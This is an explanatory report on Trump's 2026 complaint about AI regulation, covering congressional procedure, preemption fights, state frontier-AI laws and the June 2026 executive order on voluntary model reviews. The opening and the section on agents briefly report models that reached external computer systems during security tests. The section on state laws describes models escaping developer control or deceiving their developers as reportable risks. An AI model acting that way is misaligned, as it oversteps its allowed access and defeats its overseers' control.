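# Trump's August 2026 claim that Congress wants to regulate the AI industry "out of business"

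## What Trump said to Punchbowl News, and how federal AI rules are made

On August 7, 2026, Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet that covers Congress, published an interview in which President Donald Trump said that Congress wants to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) industry "out of business". Jake Sherman, a founder of Punchbowl News, interviewed him in the Roosevelt Room of the White House for the video show Fly Out Day. At the time, the United States had no federal law specifically governing the developers of the most powerful AI models. Members of Congress had written several bills to create one, but none had advanced. Weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during security tests.

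### Three words from a half-hour interview

The AI remark spread through Reuters, whose report, *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’* (Rozen, 2026), quoted only the words "out of business" from what Trump said on the subject. "Congress" and "wants" are Rozen's paraphrase. Trump may have said "Congress", "they", or "some of these people", and he may have had one bill in mind or none. Rozen did not give Sherman's question either. The trade press picked up the story the next day and repeated the same three words, also without the full sentence or the question.

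AI was a minor topic in the interview. *Trump on Thune, Johnson, Jeffries and his GOP enemies* (Sherman, 2026) gives its length as "30-plus minutes" and opens with Trump's quarrels with his own party. The midterm elections were three months away, and Trump said that many Republican voters might stay at home. In the clips that CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026) broadcast that evening, he said this was because they were "very angry at Republicans", though "not angry at me". When Sherman asked whether John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, should have another term in the post, Trump did not want to discuss it so early. He praised Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and harshly criticized Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska.

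Much of Trump's trouble with Thune concerned the filibuster, the Senate practice of holding up a bill by refusing to end debate on it. Trump wanted the Senate to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require voters nationwide to prove citizenship and show identification. Axios (2026) reported in its newsletter that morning that Republicans had neither the 60 votes to overcome a Democratic filibuster nor the 51 to abolish the practice. The newsletter opened with a summary of the interview that did not mention AI.

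### Was it a policy, a veto threat or a complaint?

PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026) treated the remark as policy. It said Trump was arguing that lawmakers risked burdening a fast-growing industry, and that his comments put the White House "more squarely on the deregulatory side". The argument about burdens is PYMNTS's own extrapolation, since its only source for the interview was the Reuters report, which quoted just three words. Still, the reading fits how the administration behaved before and after. In June it asked developers for models to test rather than seeking power to demand them. In September Trump responded to calls for guardrails by saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

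Trump's own White House had sent Congress a plan for a federal AI law in March 2026, so his August remark cannot mean that he opposed all such laws. Punchbowl News' *Tech* newsletter described the plan as a proposal for "comprehensive federal regulation". A week after it came out, Axios (2026) reported new momentum in Washington for federal AI legislation, but no agreed way to pass it and divisions among Republicans. If the August remark was a statement of policy, it seems likely that Trump disliked the duties that members of Congress had in mind and preferred the White House's version. Almost all the evidence for this reading comes from outside the interview.

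The evidence that Trump was signaling a veto is much weaker. *Trump Blocks Mandatory AI Audits* (2026), an unsigned article, presented the remark as a sign that he would oppose and might veto the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits. But the only words of Trump's it quotes are "out of business." Its headline is also wrong, because neither chamber had voted on the bill by August, so Trump had nothing to block.

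The veto did come up elsewhere in the interview, when Sherman and Trump discussed the possibility of Democrats winning the House. Sherman raised Johnson's warning that a Democratic House would mean the end of Trump's presidency, and Trump replied that he would still have "great blocking power". When Sherman suggested that he meant the veto, Trump said, in the clip that CNN aired, "No, no, I have great block -- I'm a great blocker." Elie Honig, CNN's legal analyst, said he had no idea what that meant. Honig had also thought first of the veto, but then wondered what a divided Congress would ever send Trump to veto.

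The standard way for an administration to threaten a veto is a Statement of Administration Policy, which the White House budget office usually issues when a bill is nearing a vote. Lawmakers read its wording closely. The mild form is "the administration opposes" the bill. A stronger form is that the president's advisers would recommend a veto, and the strongest is that the president will veto the bill. Trump's remark was an aside on a video show about no particular bill, which makes it a much weaker signal than any of these.

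The last and plainest reading is that Trump was complaining about Congress. This reads the least into the three words and fits their context. Trump spent a good part of the half-hour interview criticising Congress. He said Thune lacked the votes, Murkowski was "not good", and Republicans had angered their own voters. On CNN, Jeff Mason, a White House correspondent for Bloomberg, interpreted the whole interview as an attempt to shift blame onto other Republicans. A jab about AI regulation would fit that pattern. But context is the only evidence for this reading, and it doesn't rule out that Trump was also stating his policy, since he often does both at once.

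As a factual claim, Trump's remark has two parts. The first is that Congress as a body wants certain AI rules, and the second is that those rules would ruin the industry. To assess the first, it helps to know what Congress must do before a position can be attributed to it as a whole. Testing the second requires knowing what the bills would require and cost.

### Frontier models and AI agents

The bills are mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. To train such a model, developers run a program that works through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. "Most capable of its time" is a poor legal test because the standard keeps changing, so lawmakers usually count the arithmetic operations used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 state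 law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take about 3,200 years on a single chip that does 10^15 operations a second, or about 39 days on 30,000 such chips.

A company that trains models above the computing threshold is a frontier developer. The California law puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups and university laboratories are exempt from those duties. The threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, but lawmakers are worried about what the model can do. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from less computation, and a model below the threshold may match one that was above it two years before.

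An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop. The user sets a task, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. Other software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. The loop may repeat hundreds of times before the task is finished, without anyone approving the individual steps. While a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, an agent with a network connection can act directly on other people's computers, as the July incidents showed.

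### From bill to law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, but most bills die soon afterwards. The leadership refers each one to a committee with authority over its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of a committee that has not acted on it, but this seldom works. The AI proposals were still at the committee stage when Rozen wrote that they had "not yet moved forward".

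It is also where a president's displeasure matters most. In August 2026 Republicans ran both chambers, and a Republican chair who believes that Trump dislikes a bill has good reason not to schedule it for markup, which can stop the bill without a veto. An offhand remark can therefore have an effect even if it wasn't meant as a threat, and that effect would be hard to see from outside.

A bill that leaves committee goes to the floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, and its Rules Committee sets the terms of each debate. Trump told Sherman that Johnson was working with a majority of "two, three", so a handful of Republicans could defeat a party-line bill or provide the votes to pass a bipartisan one.

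The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but it first has to end debate, which under its Rule XXII takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when no seat is vacant. Republicans had fewer than 60 seats throughout 2026, so an AI bill needed votes from both parties. The rule protects AI companies from a law that only one party supports, but it also makes it harder to pass the law that the White House proposed in March. Trump's complaints about the filibuster and about AI regulation therefore conflict, because ending the filibuster would let a Republican Senate pass his AI plan but would also let a later Democratic one pass something far harsher.

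A common way around the 60-vote requirement is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Trump was pressing Thune for a vote to start that process in the week of the interview. But reconciliation would be little use for AI safety rules. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the provision then needs 60 votes to survive. A requirement that AI companies hire auditors would almost certainly fail that test.

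Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law without his signature, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Overrides are rare. In his first term, Trump vetoed ten bills and Congress overrode one veto, on January 1, 2021, to enact the annual defense bill.

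Members of Congress who cannot pass a contested measure on its own will try to attach it to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the defense bill. The president then has to sign or veto the whole bill, including pay for the armed forces, because the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998. The two-year Congress sitting in August 2026 ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

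Even a signed law may not bind companies immediately. Congress tends to set the general requirements and leave the details, such as what an auditor must examine or how fast a developer must report an incident, to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final rule, a process that commonly takes a year or more. Companies can then sue. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, so judges now interpret those statutes themselves.

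### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to reorganize an office, set conditions on what the government buys, tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to bring, or exercise a power granted by statute. He cannot use one to impose a duty on private companies unless a statute or the Constitution gives him the power to do so. In the leading case, from 1952, Harry Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

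President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI shows both the reach and the weakness of such orders. To make developers of very large models report their safety tests to the government, Biden had to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply in wartime. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, whereas repealing a statute would have required both chambers of Congress.

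The White House plan of March 2026 also began with an executive order. In December 2025, Trump told two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to draft a recommendation for Congress. Charlie Bullock said of the plan on a Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) programme in April that "it only does anything if Congress actually passes it".

The agencies that carry out such orders on AI are mostly in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, including the encryption standards that federal agencies follow. It is not a regulator, and a company that ignores a NIST guideline pays no fine unless a statute, a regulation or a government contract has made the guideline binding. NIST happened to propose guidelines for evaluating AI systems on the day the interview came out. Rozen reported that they are meant for organizations that want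 to measure the impact of their systems. Ike Harris, who directs the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit working on AI and national security, told Reuters that the guidelines were a first step towards standardizing how the government evaluates AI for itself and its contractors. A voluntary standard can influence what contractors do, since a company that wants federal business will usually meet the government's terms.

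The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI examines models by agreement with their developers and has no power of its own to license a model or stop a release.

### Federal law over state law

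Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts," a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can write preemption into a statute expressly, or judges can infer it when a company could not obey both laws or when the federal scheme is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A federal law can set a minimum standard and let states adopt stricter rules, or it can bar states from going further.

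For AI companies, whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules may matter more than any single duty in it. A developer that sells across the country has to comply with every state's AI law, so a moderate federal statute with a ceiling could leave it less regulated than before. Without a federal statute, the state laws stand. A president cannot override them by executive order. Acting alone, he can at most have the Justice Department challenge them in court, or attach conditions to federal money where a statute allows it. A president who wants the states out of AI regulation therefore needs an act of Congress, and the Senate's 60-vote rule means he needs Democratic votes to pass it.

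## January 2025 to July 2026: Trump, Congress and the states' AI laws

Three days after his second inauguration, Trump began clearing away federal AI rules with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The states' rules remained, and by the end of June 2025 he was backing a plan in Congress to stop the states from enforcing them. He was still asking for a federal law to do this in 2026.

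### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans made the first attempt to ban state AI rules by adding a clause to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the advocacy group, reprints the clause. Under the clause, for ten years no state or local government could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

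The definitions were so broad that they would have covered a bank's credit-scoring formula. They defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to guide or replace a human decision.

The clause exempted state laws with criminal penalties. It also exempted laws meant to remove barriers to AI and general laws that treat AI like any other software doing the same job, but it joined those conditions with an "and". A court reading it literally could have required a state law to meet all of them at once, and hardly any consumer-protection law is meant to speed up AI adoption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, read them as separate exceptions, which is probably what the drafters meant. Either way, the clause put no federal duties on AI companies in place of the state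 ones. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI.

In the Senate, the ban conflicted with the Byrd rule because it had little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on funding. To get a share of new federal broadband money, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put at $500 million, states would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, but many Republicans outside Washington still opposed it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

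Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz said Trump had told him the night before that the compromise was "a terrific agreement". This is Cruz's account of a private conversation, but it suggests that Trump supported a ban on state rules about 13 months before the Punchbowl interview.

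Blackburn then backed out, citing "problems with the language", and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. On July 4, Trump signed the budget bill without the ban.

That margin exaggerates the hostility to preemption. After the compromise collapsed, senators who liked the idea had little to gain by voting for the original version, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The opposition that built up before the vote is better evidence of how unpopular the ban was. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption.

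### The defense bill and the Republicans who refused

On November 18, 2025, Trump again called for federal preemption of state AI laws, writing on Truth Social, "We MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork." He said a federal standard could protect children, and he accused some states of trying to produce "Woke AI". Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to put preemption into the annual defense bill. This would have avoided a separate vote on a proposal the Senate had rejected in July.

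Leading Republicans objected within days. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) named Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. DeSantis called the defense-bill plan "an insult to voters". Sanders, a press secretary in Trump's first term, told Congress to drop it and "protect our kids and communities". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that she had also led the Republican governors' letter against the ban proposed that summer. Cruz and Scalise sided with Trump, as did Jay Obernolte, a California congressman who works on AI policy.

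Opponents kept the ban out of the defense bill, whose text lawmakers published on December 7 (Quinlan, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*). The next morning, Trump announced that he would sign an executive order instead. In a post that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reproduced from a news story, he warned that if 50 states had a say in the rules and approvals, AI would "BE DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY!" The same day, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNBC that some states wanted to regulate AI companies "within an inch of their lives", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules*.

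### What the order of December 11, 2025 told agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal agencies to pressure the states through lawsuits, grants and new claims of federal authority, but it does not suspend any state law.

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Its suggested grounds were that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override them. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose eligibility for part of their federal broadband funding, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with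 such laws unless the states promised not to enforce them while receiving the money. Five months before Trump's order, the Senate had rejected Cruz's version of the ban, which also used broadband money as leverage.

Trump also asked two independent regulators to find grounds for preemption in the statutes they enforce. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", with a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as the target. The order's theory is that such a law may force a model to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently, and that giving customers those answers is deceptive. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state standards.

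Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's, but the Commerce Department's list also had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's frontier law, which consists largely of disclosure requirements, was due to take effect three weeks later.

None of this amounted to a national standard. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) had made the same point about a leaked draft of the order. Trump conceded this in the order by telling his advisers to recommend a federal statute. They could not propose overriding state laws on child safety or on the states' own use of AI, and could affect data center laws only through general permitting reforms. The child-safety exception addressed Blackburn's complaint from the summer.

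### The March 2026 framework

The result was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20. According to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), the framework is four pages long and has 27 recommendations in seven areas. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) noted that the framework gives no details on how to turn the recommendations into legislation.

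The recommendations on children are the most demanding for companies. Under these recommendations, Congress would require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It would also require "commercially reasonable" age checks, such as a parent's confirmation, and give parents tools to control privacy, screen time and content. Existing limits on collecting children's data would apply to AI training. But Congress would avoid vague content standards and "open-ended liability", and states could still enforce their general child-protection laws.

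The framework's section on communities is mostly about energy and local business. It recommends that Congress prevent data centers from raising households' electricity bills, while speeding up permits for the centers and their on-site power plants. It also recommends that Congress strengthen efforts against AI-assisted scams and help small businesses adopt AI through grants and tax incentives. The framework's only recommendation that mentions frontier models is that national security agencies should have the technical skill to understand them and should plan for the risks, in part by consulting the developers.

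The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but it wants Congress to leave the question to the courts and watch the cases for any gaps. It asks Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, and protecting people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news. It also wants Congress to stop federal agencies from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons, and to give citizens a way to seek redress when agencies try.

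To promote innovation, the White House suggested that Congress set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and open federal datasets for training AI models. It said Congress should rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, and should not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". For workers, it suggested adding AI training to existing education programs, studying how AI changes jobs, and supporting land-grant colleges.

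The last part is the preemption Trump had wanted since the previous summer, under which Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their zoning powers over data centers. But they could no longer regulate AI development, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. Zoning had become an awkward subject for Republicans. According to the Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, many members of Congress who had voted for the 2025 ban were later campaigning on "local control" of data centers.

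These recommendations would regulate chatbots for children but place almost no rules on the development of frontier models. They do not require audits, published safety plans or incident reports, and they would stop the states from requiring them.

Even Republicans who wanted a federal law disagreed about its contents. Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn published her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. She also proposed repealing Section 230, the law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post.

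### The patchwork argument and the reply to it

Trump's case for preemption rested on the cost of obeying 50 different sets of rules. A large company can pay lawyers to track every state legislature, but a start-up with ten employees cannot, and the December order mentions start-ups in particular. Developers also tend to train one model for the whole country, so the strictest state may set the rules for everyone. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025). When the Senate removed the ban, Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration.

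Critics replied that overriding the states' rules without writing federal ones leaves no rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the 2025 ban "a great congressional inaction". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who campaigned against the ban with other parents whose children had died after online harms, said it would let companies market dangerous products with "no rules and no accountability". Cochrane made the same objection from the right, writing in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, an opinion piece for Fox News, that the House bill offered "no federal guardrails".

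"No rules" is a slight exaggeration, because fraud and negligence laws still apply to AI companies. But it is basically right as a criticism of the 2025 ban, which would have removed the rules written for AI and put nothing in their place for ten years. The ban would also have removed much of the industry's reason to want a federal law, since companies would no longer have had state laws to fear. The March framework partly addresses the criticism by proposing federal duties to protect children. It proposes no such duties for frontier models, which states had by then begun to write laws about.

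### What California, New York and Illinois required

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, between the Senate vote and the push to amend the defense bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act eight days after Trump's December order and an amended version a week after the March framework. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended version closely tracked California's law. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

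| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
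| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define in almost the same words. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

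A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them inside the company. The developer writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them or misleading the public about them. The states do not say how safe a model has to be. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a short report with each new model, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments.

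The incident reports cover only "critical safety incidents", which must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would usually not have to report it under these laws, unless the damage was enormous or the model had deceived its developer in that way.

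Illinois went furthest by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met its reporting duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be viewed on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

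Lawyers disagreed about whether these laws formed a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) described an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers, because the thresholds are identical and a company that complies with Illinois's law will have done most of the work needed to comply with the other two. The revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties. Trump's argument is stronger for the many other state AI laws, on subjects such as hiring and deepfakes, which have no common model and can affect much smaller businesses.

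The states left room for a federal law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the state to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act if the federal law also requires independent audits. California and Illinois also bar their cities from writing frontier-model rules, applying a version of Trump's argument to local governments.

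### Which federal law would Trump have accepted?

Before the Punchbowl interview, Trump had repeatedly asked for a federal AI law. It had to override the states' rules on AI development and leave enforcement to existing agencies, not a new AI regulator. It could require companies to protect children, but he did not want it to make developers liable for other people's crimes.

He had said much less about the duties in the state frontier laws. The March framework does not mention audits or incident reports, but their omission from a four-page plan is weaker evidence than stated opposition would be. His December order asked for a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard. He might therefore have accepted a federal law like California's, as long as it replaced the states' versions. Mandatory audits would have been harder to reconcile with his demand for a "minimally burdensome" standard, and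 in June 2026 he chose a voluntary arrangement for government testing of new models.

Seventeen days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Its requirements included audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. Trump would care a great deal whether such a bill also overrode state laws, but it would impose the kind of duties he had wanted Congress to stop the states from imposing. In December 2025, he had warned that the states would destroy the AI industry and looked to Congress to prevent it, but by August 2026 he was accusing Congress of much the same thing.

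## May to August 2026: the White House sets up voluntary model reviews

In the spring of 2026, while Trump was waiting for Congress to take up his framework, his staff began planning for the government to examine the most powerful AI models before their release. They were responding to Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up.

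Hospital technicians can use a model like this to find and patch flaws in their software, but criminals can use it to find the same flaws and break in. If a developer releases the model to everyone on the same day, criminals may attack before technicians can patch the flaws, since patching thousands of systems takes longer than attacking one. Most of the White House's plan follows from the idea that a few weeks' head start would let the government and the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids fix some of the flaws first.

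It was still a large change for this administration. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About two months before the May report, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. White House staff were now drafting guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models despite that designation.

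Axios described several plans. The most ambitious, for which it cited The New York Times, was an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April, and people at the leading companies said they were cooperating, in part to avoid "more draconian steps".

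The Commerce Department already had a modest version of such a system. On May 5 it announced agreements for CAISI, its testing center, to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Five of the main American developers had therefore agreed to government testing before Trump signed the order. The order would bring in the intelligence agencies, focus the reviews on hacking and give selected outsiders early access.

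### The signing that Trump called off

Under the draft order that reached Trump in May, the government would ask developers to give it their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 at an Oval Office event that executives from several companies planned to attend. He called off the signing hours beforehand, as Binkley and O'Brien reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

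Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. According to Politico, whose account Gulf News retold in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, it was David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March. Officials thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the signing he began to worry aloud that the voluntary reviews could one day become mandatory. In the morning he called Trump without warning the White House staff. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called, and that the three men together persuaded Trump not to sign.

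Musk called this false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote. He added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign the order. Meta also said Zuckerberg and Trump had spoken only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

The evidence for Sacks's call is good, since several outlets reported it and none of the denials concern him. The evidence against Musk and Zuckerberg comes from anonymous sources, and both men's denials are about when they spoke to Trump. Those denials don't fully rebut Semafor's report, in which sources said that all three men had persuaded "the White House", where they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Musk and Zuckerberg could have lobbied Trump's staff without speaking to him, although Musk's statement that he never knew what was in the order is hard to reconcile with a campaign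 against it.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source quoted in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source was hardly neutral, and also called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. But the source's description of Trump fits what he told Punchbowl News eleven weeks later. The calls were also cited as evidence that technology executives had too much influence over the administration, though the industry was divided on this order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both favored the voluntary reviews.

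### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed a narrower version on June 2, without a ceremony. It cut the review window from 90 days to 30. PBS suggested that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome in a fast-moving, competitive industry. That is plausible, because a three-month delay can erase much of a model's lead over its rivals.

The signed text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the reviews.

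The reviews apply to a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves the agencies to define. They were to develop tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to be covered. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Testing abilities directly avoids the weakness of the states' computing threshold. But the order makes the testing process classified, so a developer may have to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, whereas it can predict from its own records whether a model will exceed California's threshold.

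A developer that chose to take part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will have the model early.

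The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. The public might wait longer, depending on how long the partners have the model to themselves, and the order sets no length for that stage. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the reviewers find something alarming.

The order also sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, if the agencies defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This probably means that the NSA can test any model it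 can obtain, including those already on sale. The order gives the agency no way to get an unreleased model from an unwilling developer.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump may have added this statement to meet Sacks's objection, although Semafor had reported that the May version would not have created a licensing regime either. The statement has little legal effect. It stops agencies from citing Section 3 as authority to require a license, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve any powers agencies have under other laws.

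The White House played down the executive order. It said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The firm considered the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far.

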